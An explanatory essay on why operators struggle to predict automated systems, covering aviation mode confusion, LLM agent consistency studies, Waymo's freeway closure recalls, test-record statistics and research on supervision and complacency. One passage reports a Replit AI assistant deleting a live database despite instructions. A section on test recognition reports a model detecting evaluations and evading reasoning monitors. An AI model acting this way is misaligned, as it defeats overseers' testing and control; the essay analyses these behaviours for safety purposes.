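Accounts of the pilots' role in the accident differed. The Independent reported the interim findings under the headline *Airbus crash report points to human error* (1994). A short synopsis, *The A330 Flight-Test Accident in Toulouse*, describes questions about whether the cockpit and the aircraft's behaviour had helped or hindered the pilots. The magazine report claimed that the crew noticed the problem at once and let it continue for about 12 seconds to study it. The commission instead listed among the contributing factors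 the crew's inability to identify the autopilot's mode and their confidence in how the aircraft would react.

If the commission was right, even a very expert operator can fail to foresee a mode change. Airbus's chief test pilot was on board, and few people can have known the A330 better. But the flight was experimental and the captain was unusually busy, so the crash is weak evidence about how often airline pilots would make the same mistake. Airbus later advised airlines to disconnect the A330's autopilot and limit the nose-up angle if an engine failed at low speed, which suggests that the company did not think the crew's actions were the only problem.

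### How conditions and errors multiply

Suppose a machine's behaviour depends on 20 conditions, each of which is either met or not. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Trying one every second would take about twelve days, and each extra condition would double the time. But the operator may not need to consider every combination. If the machine acts only when all 20 conditions are met, the operator has just one rule to remember. The number of combinations matters more when the rule has many exceptions, or when nobody can state it.

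Errors also accumulate over time. If an operator predicts each step of a machine's behaviour with 99% accuracy, the chance of predicting 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To do as well over 1,000 steps, the operator would need 99.9% accuracy on each step.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Without that assumption, the same average accuracy is compatible with almost any share of fully correct forecasts. If the operator makes exactly one mistake in every run of 100 steps, no forecast is fully correct. If all the mistakes fall in one run out of every 100, then 99 of those 100 forecasts are fully correct and the other is wrong at every step. Mode confusion is probably closer to the second case, because a pilot who has the right mode in mind will predict well for a long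 time, while one who has the wrong mode in mind may get several things wrong in a row.

The calculation also assumes that the operator makes the whole forecast in advance. An operator who is watching the system can correct the forecast after each step, as the captain in the simulator did when his aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The correction helps only if the operator has time to act on it.

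### Machines that learn, change and react to each other

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic, using a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and has no list of modes to count. The program that does the arithmetic may be short and have few branches, so its cyclomatic complexity can be low even if the network's behaviour is much more intricate than an autopilot's. Nobody wrote down the conditions under which such a network will classify a shape as a pedestrian, so an operator has to generalise from examples of what the network has done.

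Rueß (2022) writes in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that safety engineering usually covers only deterministic systems in well-defined settings, and normally relies on a human operator as the last resort. Extending this practice to learned systems would leave the operator to deal with whatever the engineers failed to predict, without giving the operator a better way to predict it.

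A machine can also change through further learning, like the general's adaptive weapons. Rueß gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that quickly became abusive on a social network. Its developers could simply take it offline, which is harder to do with a machine halfway through a physical task.

Smaller changes can also cause trouble. In one common mode for changing altitude, a descending 737 starts to climb as soon as the pilot begins turning the knob to a higher altitude, whereas a 757 keeps descending until the pilot stops turning it. Pilots who change aircraft often learn the new one as a list of differences from the old one. Vakil and Hansman think this works for similar aircraft, but warn that pilots may lose track of differences in modes they rarely use. A software update could cause the same problem for operators who stay with one machine.

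When several machines react to each other, knowing how each one behaves alone may not be enough to predict what they will do together. Suppose two shops let programs set the price of the same book. One program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 10% more. Each rule is easy to predict, but every round of changes multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089, so the price nearly doubles every eight rounds. A shopkeeper who knew only one of the rules would not predict this increase.

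The number of joint states also rises quickly as machines are added. Five machines with 20 modes each have 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations of modes. Rueß expects future systems to be federations of such machines whose members change, in which case the operator may not know which machines are involved.

### AI agents that do the same task differently

AI agents are also hard to predict because the same agent may do the same task differently each time. These agents are language models that call tools, such as programs that search a mailbox or add an event to a calendar. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models each do 19 office-style tasks ten times (1,140 runs in total). The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

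Yagubyan scored how similar two runs were by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other. For example, if one run searches, reads and sends, and another only searches and sends, they differ by one change out of three steps, and the similarity is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. On a separate measure, the inputs the agent gave each tool, such as search terms and dates, had an average overlap between runs of only 0.69. Part of this gap comes from how the measures are defined, because two runs that call different tools at the same step score zero for overlap there.

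An operator who has seen one run can therefore predict the order of tools in the next run fairly well, and the details less well. Many of the differences in detail were harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice", and they did not predict whether the agent succeeded. But agents completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time when the order of tools was highly consistent, compared with 61.2% when it was less consistent. This does not show that consistency causes success, because easy tasks would probably produce more of both.

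The wording of the request also mattered. The overlap in details was 0.52 for deliberately vague tasks, such as helping to prepare for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for the others. Operators can therefore make an agent somewhat more predictable by telling it more precisely what they want.

Sixty percent of first divergences occurred in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could catch much of the variation by checking only those steps. But even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so the first two steps were a large part of the work. Checking only those steps might fail badly for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

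The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and each run stopped after at most ten rounds. Agents in late 2026 can work for hours, so these figures don't measure how such agents behave. If two runs had a 5% chance of diverging at each step, independently of earlier steps, only about 0.6% of pairs would still match after 100 steps. But a coding agent that keeps working until its program passes a set of tests could take different steps every time and still deliver a working program.

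*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how consistent an agent's results are from how consistent the steps it takes are. If the agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of runs, its score for consistent results is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1 because its results are predictable, like those of the delivery robot stuck at the kerb.

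Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They define reliability more broadly than usual, combining consistency with how well an agent copes with small disturbances and whether its stated confidence matches its success. The study therefore did not directly measure how well operators could predict these agents, but its result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will behave more consistently.

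Sometimes how an agent reaches a result matters, even if the result is usually good. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An operator needs to know whether an agent will do something like that, even if they may not need to know most of what it will do in an afternoon.

### When complexity does little harm

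Complexity does not always make a system less predictable. Flying has generally become safer with each generation of more automated airliners, but an aircraft can be safer without being more predictable. In a follow-up survey of Boeing 757 pilots that Vakil and Hansman describe, more than half said the automation still surprised them after at least a year on the aircraft.

Software that makes a machine respond more uniformly provides more direct counterexamples. An older aircraft's response to the controls changes with its speed and can become treacherous near a stall. The A320's computer processes the pilot's commands so that the aircraft responds more consistently across conditions. Near a stall, the computer changes how it interprets the stick, so that pulling the stick all the way back gives the most lift available without stalling the aircraft. This requires more software and an extra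 control rule, but it leaves the pilot with less to predict.

A good display can also compensate for complexity. Airliners can steer themselves along a long series of programmed points, and a moving map shows the pilot the planned route and the aircraft's position. For climbs and descents, pilots had mostly text and a few symbols. About 70% of the transitions that pilots named in the survey were vertical. The poorer display may be part of the reason, but vertical flight is also more complicated because it involves both pitch and thrust, and the survey results don't show how much each factor contributed. The A320 display is a clearer example. On early models, a descent of 3,300 feet per minute looked almost the same as one of 3.3 degrees. Later models show the rate with four digits and the angle with two, which makes the modes easier to tell apart even though the autopilot is no simpler.

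Greater capability can also make results easier to predict, as with the chess engine. Consistency cannot be independent of capability at the very top of Rabanser and colleagues' scale, although they treat it as independent. An agent that succeeds at least 99% of the time on every task must score at least 0.96 for consistent results, though the steps it takes can still vary as much as before.

Hiding complexity from operators is harmless only while their simple picture of the system remains accurate. Pilots seldom change the selected altitude just as a 737 is about to level off, so the aircraft's timer hardly ever matters, but they also get very little practice with the situation in which it does.

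## How a more complex environment makes prediction harder

A machine can become harder to predict when its environment changes, even if the machine itself stays the same. For example, a small robot might have one rule, which is to drive straight until it bumps into something and then turn right 90 degrees. If it starts in an empty rectangular room, facing a wall squarely, it drives to the wall, turns, follows the wall to the corner, turns again, and keeps lapping the room clockwise until its battery runs out. Anyone who has watched one lap can predict where it will be in a minute.

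Adding a table and six chairs leaves the robot's rule unchanged, but its route now depends on whether it clips a chair leg or just misses it. A centimetre's difference can send it to the other side of the room. Someone who can see the furniture could still work out the route by measuring carefully, so B, the score of the best possible operator, is still 100% for them, but reaching it takes far more work. For someone in the next room who can't see where the chairs are, B itself is lower.

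### Rare events, reactions and adversaries

Many real environments contain events that are individually rare but collectively common. Suppose that 1,000 different oddities, such as a burst water main or a street party, could affect a delivery robot's trip, and that each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. The chance of meeting at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The operator should therefore expect something odd on roughly one trip in ten, but will seldom have seen that particular oddity before. As a result, the operator will learn to expect surprises much sooner than they learn what the robot will do in each case.

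People and animals react to a machine, much as the two pricing programs reacted to each other. If a cat runs away from the robot in the furnished room, the robot's route depends on where the cat goes, which depends on the robot's route. Past observations may also go out of date. Drivers who learn that a self-driving car always gives way might start cutting in front of it, and the car would then meet traffic unlike what its developer studied.

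An adversary can deliberately exploit the robot's weaknesses. If one arrangement of furniture in a million traps the robot, 1,000 random trials have about a 0.1% chance of including it, but a child who discovers that arrangement can set it up every day. Random testing estimates how often a weakness will come up by chance, which is little guide to how often it will come up once somebody is looking for it. The robot's simple rule helps both its owner and the child predict what it will do.

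### When there is too much to explain

Scali and Macredie (2019) argue in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* that the environment limits how far a machine can make its behaviour easier to predict by keeping its operator informed. They define transparency as an agent's ability to make someone aware of its goals, actions, reasoning and expectations about the future. They consider how time pressure, unpredictability and the number of things to keep track of affect transparency.

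Time pressure leaves less time to give and understand explanations. A machine may cope with the faster pace, but a person's capacity to take in information stays about the same, so the machine has to compress its messages or leave some out. In unpredictable surroundings, a machine may also be able to forecast events that look random to its operator, using a statistical model that is hard to explain, especially while events are unfolding. As the number of vehicles, people or targets grows, the operator needs a larger mental model to understand the machine's messages.

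Scali and Macredie illustrate this with a human pilot who drives a vehicle over rough ground while a software navigator tells the pilot which points to visit. New points keep arriving during the mission. When there are only a few, the navigator can give the exact position of each and the planned order of visits. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot needs five seconds to take in each new point, so twelve a minute would take up all of the pilot's time. If fifteen a minute arrive, the backlog grows by three a minute, and after ten minutes the pilot is hearing messages that are two minutes old. The pilot then does not know the navigator's current plan, even though every message is accurate.

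Scali and Macredie propose that the navigator should then switch to a more abstract picture, which shows where the points are dense and gives the exact position of only the next one. This might work, but the pilot can then predict only the next action and the general direction of travel, not the route. The switch also gives the navigator something like a second mode, and a pilot who misses it could misread everything that follows. Scali and Macredie recognize this risk and suggest training pilots on both pictures and marking the change clearly. Their argument consists of hypotheses that they planned to test in a virtual environment. The claim that capacity is limited is hard to dispute, but the limit for a given team has to be measured.

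When there is no time pressure, the machine can explain everything and wait for approval. Scali and Macredie point out that it then becomes an adviser and no longer makes decisions autonomously. So when an operator can be fully informed, they could usually have made the decision anyway.

### Operating conditions

If nobody can explain every situation to the operator in time, another approach is to use the system only in situations for which its developer designed and tested it. These operating conditions include places, weather and traffic, and engineers of self-driving cars call them the operational design domain. The test results are some guide to what the system will do in these conditions. It may still work in others, but the operator has little reason to expect that from the tests.

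Any such list describes the world coarsely. "Freeways in dry weather" covers both an empty freeway and one with a row of cones across a lane. A machine can therefore be within its listed operating conditions and still face a situation that nobody tested. The limits also help only if someone, or the machine itself, can tell when it has reached them. In May 2026, the US road safety regulator acknowledged a recall of 3,791 driving systems made by the robotaxi company Waymo, because their software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo narrowed the operating conditions by adding weather limits, which is sensible because a forecast of heavy rain is much easier to check than the depth of the water ahead.

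### Waymo's cars and closed freeway lanes

Construction closures caused Waymo more persistent trouble. By November 2026 the company allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The cars have no driver, but Waymo's remote assistance staff can help them. Nearby road workers and police officers also have an interest in knowing what the cars will do.

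The sequence below comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July, and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which describes the recall notice that followed in November.

| 2026 | What the cars did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
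| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight more incidents involving closed lanes | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| A few days later | Three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones | Waymo filed another recall on 19 November |

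On 11 November, before the last recall, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The department cited three cars that had entered a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, apparently the same three as in the table. It also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. To return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

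The July report gives two causes for the spring incidents. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause shows how reasonable rules can produce a surprising action in some surroundings. Avoiding hazards and staying out of closed lanes are both sensible, but at some closures the car could apparently follow one rule only by breaking the other. An engineer who checked each rule separately might have missed the conflict.

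Waymo's remedy changed these priorities, improved recognition of construction zones and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The company also made changes to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one. Similar incidents still happened in the autumn, so these measures were not enough, though they may have prevented others. Estimating how often the cars failed at closures would also require counting the closures they handled correctly.

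After April, someone at Waymo could certainly have foreseen this kind of failure. By October, anyone who knew the history should have expected that some car might enter a closed lane. Predicting which car and which lane was much harder. But the incidents came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so once one car has entered a closure, the next entry there is much easier to predict. This helps only if someone who can reroute the other cars learns of the first entry in time.

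The car on Interstate 280 had a different problem, because police officers were improvising. Waymo's second November recall involved the same problem, as its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Both recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Human drivers usually understand what an officer wants even if the exact gesture is new to them. A developer can collect examples of gestures, but officers do not use a fixed set of them.

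### Safe on average and surprising in one place

Over the same period, Waymo reported that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries in 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together these figures imply about 1,026 such crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo.

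An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The difference was 68% across four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Crashes with injuries were 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The study compared 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The crash reports ran only to December 2024, so the study does not measure how the cars performed on freeways in 2026.

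Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than local human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. San Francisco's streets may be harder for the software, but each figure also depends on how the local drivers behave. In Phoenix, where Waymo's cars did best against human drivers, they drove into construction zones six times in April 2026.

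The incidents that California cited are consistent with Waymo's crash statistics. According to Waymo, they caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not affect a comparison of crashes. Even if one had injured a worker, it would have added one crash to about 185. The average is useful to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi. But an 82% reduction in injuries across several cities is little help to a worker putting out cones on Highway 101, who needs to know whether the approaching car will stay in its lane.

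### How much a clean test record can show

Waymo expands in steps, from closed courses to phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The more of this testing a machine passes, the more confident its operator can be, and the operator can calculate that confidence with a simple method.

Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

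(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in this bound, which statisticians call the rule of three, appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. The machine's true failure rate may be far lower, but if it were higher than 1%, 300 trials without a failure would have been unlikely.

The rule requires much more testing when failures have to be very rare. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million hours, a developer needs about three million hours of operation without a failure. One machine running day and night would take 342 years. A thousand machines would take about four months, which is feasible for a taxi fleet but not for a new type of aircraft. If one failure occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

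### When the field differs from the test

The rule of three assumes that the developer tests the same machine, in independent trials, under the conditions in which people will use it. Waymo's experience does not fully fit any of these assumptions. The company changes its software, so strictly speaking the count should restart with each update. Most of the program stays the same, so the earlier miles still provide some evidence, but how much is a matter of judgement. The trials are also not fully independent when a thousand cars run the same software. If they all pass the same closure on the same night, the developer learns a great deal about that closure but little about how the cars will handle others.

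A long test record can be weak evidence of safety when a system operates in conditions that were rare in testing. Suppose a car completes a million test trips without failing, and 100 of these pass a construction closure. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is about three in a million for all trips, but about 3% for trips that pass a closure. If the operator now sends the car to a city where every trip passes a closure, only those 100 test trips are relevant, and the bound that applies is 10,000 times larger.

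Simulating closures provides more trials of the right kind and is much safer for the workers. But a simulation contains only what its makers put in. Rueß warns that machines may behave unexpectedly when they move from virtual training to the physical world, and doubts that any "digital twin" can match reality as closely as the name suggests. A simulated test could therefore give a very precise estimate of how the car performs in the simulation without accurately predicting how it performs on real roads.

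Predicting how an autonomous system will behave is especially hard for armed forces, because they cannot test it against the actual enemy, who will be looking for weaknesses. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carol Kuntz pointed out that the Pentagon lacks tools for predicting how accurate its AI will be. Without such tools, a commander who receives an accuracy figure from a test range has to guess how accurate the system will be elsewhere.

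### AI models that recognise a test

A system can also behave differently in the field than in tests because it can detect when it is being tested. Even a simple system can do this. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and to reduce their pollution fully only during the test, a practice that came to light in 2015. The tests measured the exhaust correctly but understated what the cars emitted on the road.

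Some AI models can do the same thing without anyone programming them to. A language model may detect signs that a task is artificial, such as an implausibly convenient set of files, and behave differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

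A model could recognise every test and still act as it would anywhere else, but the developer has to establish this instead of assuming it. Suppose, pessimistically, that a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 1,000 tests, the rule of three seems to give an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. But only about 100 of those tests are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the proper bound is about 3%. If the model recognises every test, the results give no bound, however many more tests of the same sort the developer runs.

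Developers can try to make tests more realistic, or they can monitor the model in real use. The finding about monitors weakens the second option, at least where monitoring relies on what the model writes in its reasoning. Operators can also keep their own records. An operator who has checked an agent's results on 500 ordinary tasks and found no serious failure can put the rate of serious failures below about 0.6% per task. A developer could get a much tighter bound from a million tests, but the operator's bound comes from the work the operator needs done, and it holds as long as the next task resembles the last 500.

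## Why supervising a machine makes it harder to anticipate

Supervising a machine can teach people what it usually does while making them worse at anticipating when it will do something else. An operator learns something about an agent from 500 uneventful checks, but may also see less reason to look closely at the next result.

### From running a process to watching it

A worker who keeps the water in a tank at two metres by opening and closing a valve makes a small prediction with each adjustment, and the water level soon shows whether it was right. If the company installs a controller to work the valve, the worker's job is to watch it and take over if it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this apparently easier job can be harder to do well. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits.

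A worker who supervises a machine first loses practice at controlling the process by hand. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles quickly, whereas beginners overshoot in both directions. These skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when. If a plant needs a manual takeover twice a year and has five crews, each crew will take over about once every two and a half years. After such a gap, a worker may make a water level swing and then be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too big.

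Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge thought that people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Most supervisors in her day had run plants by hand, and she reported a concern that automated systems depended on skills that later generations would never have.

An operator who remembers how a process works may still not know its current state. Bainbridge says that operators in active control keep in mind a set of predictions and decisions about the process, not the raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so someone who has to take over quickly must act without it. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it.

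The controller also hides early signs of a fault. Suppose the tank springs a leak that grows by one litre per minute every minute, and the controller can add up to 30 extra litres per minute. The level will stay at two metres for half an hour and then start to fall. A worker adjusting the valve by hand would probably have noticed much earlier that they had to keep opening it further. Bainbridge calls this camouflage, because the controller hides the trend until it can no longer correct it.

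Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making people write down the readings does not necessarily help, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Lee (1989), in *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit*, describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost cabin pressure over 40 minutes. No one in the crew noticed, though the instruments displayed the problem accurately throughout.

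When a machine usually works well, close attention also seems unnecessary. If it fails seriously on one shift in 200, about 61% of operators will see no failure in their first 100 shifts (0.995¹⁰⁰). They can reasonably conclude that it is reliable, and looking away from it will nearly always do no harm.

When the machine fails, the operator suddenly has to take over. Something is probably wrong with the process by then, so controlling it requires unusual actions. Bainbridge points out that the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average at this moment. But operators are less likely to be that skilled after a long period of supervision, and less likely to have a light workload in an emergency.

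### Two arguments about automation

Bainbridge's main argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. What remains is mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.
3. To do this well, a person needs skills, knowledge and a current picture of the process, which come from running it.
4. The automation now runs it.

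She concludes that designers have given the operator a task that only someone in active control can do. The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, since some pilots, for instance, regularly fly by hand to keep their skills. The argument therefore shows that an operator will lose these abilities unless something replaces the lost practice, and the most successful systems by themselves provide the least practice.

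Bainbridge also argues that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." A company often installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator then cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was inadequate for this work, it is unclear why the operator's opinion should count when it differs from the computer's decision.

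That is too strong as a general claim, because people can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. A spectator who could never choose Deep Blue's moves can see that it has lost its queen for nothing, and the worker can see water on the floor. But they may recognise the bad result too late, so an operator who must prevent the harm needs to anticipate it.

Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), made a related argument that she called the automation conundrum. It goes roughly as follows:

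1. The more a machine does, and the more reliably it does it, the more its operator trusts it and attends to other things.
2. An operator who attends to other things, and no longer makes the decisions, has less situation awareness.
3. Taking over successfully requires situation awareness.
4. Even a very good machine will sometimes meet a situation it cannot handle.

Improving a machine makes its failures rarer but leaves the operator less able to deal with those that remain. Bainbridge came close to this conclusion before Endsley, who emphasizes what the operator knows at the moment of failure more than skills that fade over years.

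Improving a machine can make it safer overall even if its operator becomes worse at anticipating failures. Suppose a machine fails ten times a year and its operator catches 80% of the failures, so two get through. An improved version fails once a year, but the operator, now out of touch, catches only 30%. On average 0.7 failures a year get through, which is much safer. But the operator now misses most of the failures that occur, so anyone who investigates a failure will usually find that the operator was supposed to be watching and did not anticipate it.

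### What pilots knew about their automation

An early study of professional supervisors of automation, *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. Volunteers answered a questionnaire in two rounds a year apart, with 166 pilots in the first and 133 in the second. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft, but about 55% still found the automation surprising after a year, and about 20% said there were modes and features they did not understand.

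*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* describes a partial repeat of Wiener's survey about ten years later at another airline. The 562 pilots who sent usable replies had flown the 757 or the similar 767 for an average of 2,657 hours, and their answers followed a pattern remarkably like that of Wiener's pilots. The researchers found the similarity suspicious because they had also interviewed pilots who were about to train on the Airbus A320, and those who had never flown an automated airliner voiced the same sorts of concerns as those who had. Answers to such surveys may partly reflect what pilots commonly say about automation, so they are weaker evidence of how often it surprises any particular pilot.

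Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, partly avoided this problem by asking for actual incidents. They surveyed 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 about its flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route, and 135 replied. Pilots with surprises to report may have been more likely to reply. Of the 104 who had not flown a highly automated aircraft before, 72% said the automation still surprised them, compared with 42% (8 of 19) of those who had. Experience with automation therefore seems to make surprises less common, though the second group is small.

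In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft reached the displayed point for starting its descent but stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, and the speed rose to the maximum limit. In 28 other reports, pilots said they were surprised when the automation changed mode without a command.

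Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots individually on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which took about an hour. Fourteen were experienced on this type of cockpit, with an average of 1,011 hours, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, and the researchers asked questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine jobs such as changing the route. On seven less routine tasks and questions, more than 14 showed gaps in what they knew:

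- **Abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots.** Below 64 knots the automatic throttle will push the engines back to takeoff power unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots left this step out.
- **Leaving the approach mode.** The autopilot offered three ways to do this once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams. Three pilots knew all three, and seven knew none.
- **Predicting the mode display during takeoff.** Five pilots correctly expected both of the indications that would appear.

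The researchers also cut off the radio beam that guides the descent. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display where its indications had disappeared.

The pilots Sarter and Woods studied could operate the system well and still fail to predict what it would do outside their normal routine. Experience did not close most of these gaps, since trained pilots and trainees differed greatly on only three tasks. A pilot could supervise the system for a thousand hours without learning what it would do in an aborted takeoff. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots have little incentive to learn about a mode they can work around. The study cannot show that supervising caused the gaps, because it had no comparison group of pilots who flew by hand, and poor displays and training probably contributed.

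According to the aviation journalist Learmount, a two-year review by the US Federal Aviation Administration concluded that highly automated airliners often surprise pilots and sometimes leave them dangerously confused.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) showed in two experiments with 40 people that automation complacency depends partly on how people divide their attention. Participants did a simplified flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

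After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine performed at a constant rate were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was consistently poor, so a good record was apparently not the only reason the group checked less. When a machine performs at a steady rate, nothing reminds its operator to reconsider how closely to watch it. Engineers and anyone who has to predict a machine want consistency, but it can also make operators less likely to catch failures.

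When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently whether the routine was constant or variable. This suggests that complacency depends heavily on what else the operator has to do. The company that sets the operator's workload can therefore make complacency more or less likely. The result does not refute the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cites, since that limit concerns displays on which very little happens.

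Automating one task may also affect the operator's other tasks. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, had twelve pilots steer a simulated aircraft and watch a panel of lights and gauges, while a computer helped with a third task, attacking targets on the ground. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified each target and the pilot released the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon, but the pilot still had to keep track of how many targets it destroyed correctly. Pilots responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation. Watching the computer attack may have taken more attention than releasing the weapon. Hancock had suspected something like this, reasoning that people find it stressful to be responsible for an action they cannot immediately control.

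Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Unlike complacency, in which the operator fails to look, it can affect someone who is looking carefully. It leads to errors of omission, when people do nothing because the machine did not alert them, and errors of commission, when they follow its advice despite good evidence against it. Drivers make an error of omission when they miss a road closure because the navigation system did not report it, and an error of commission when they drive past the barrier because the system directed them straight on.

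### The dispute over degrees of automation

If supervision weakens foresight, the more a machine does, the worse its operator should perform when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The stages of work were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given stage or took over a later one.

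For each measure, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the measure always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no trend.

| As automation increased | Average tau | Probability of so strong a trend by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance when people had to take over | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 0.049 |
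| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 | 0.056 |

More automation was clearly better as long as it worked. The losses are less certain because their probabilities come from one-sided tests, which count only trends in the expected direction. On ordinary two-sided tests, neither loss would reach the usual 5% threshold. Many of the experiments also compared only a few degrees of automation, and some didn't include a takeover. The losses seemed most likely when the machine went from analysing information to choosing actions, which makes sense if people keep track of a situation partly by deciding what to do about it.

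Some researchers doubted that such results were much use to designers. David Kaber was concerned that individual experiments did not show consistent trends. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defending the trade-off and arguing that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning went further than Kaber. They think complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so one cannot deduce how people will perform in a power station from their performance in a laboratory task.

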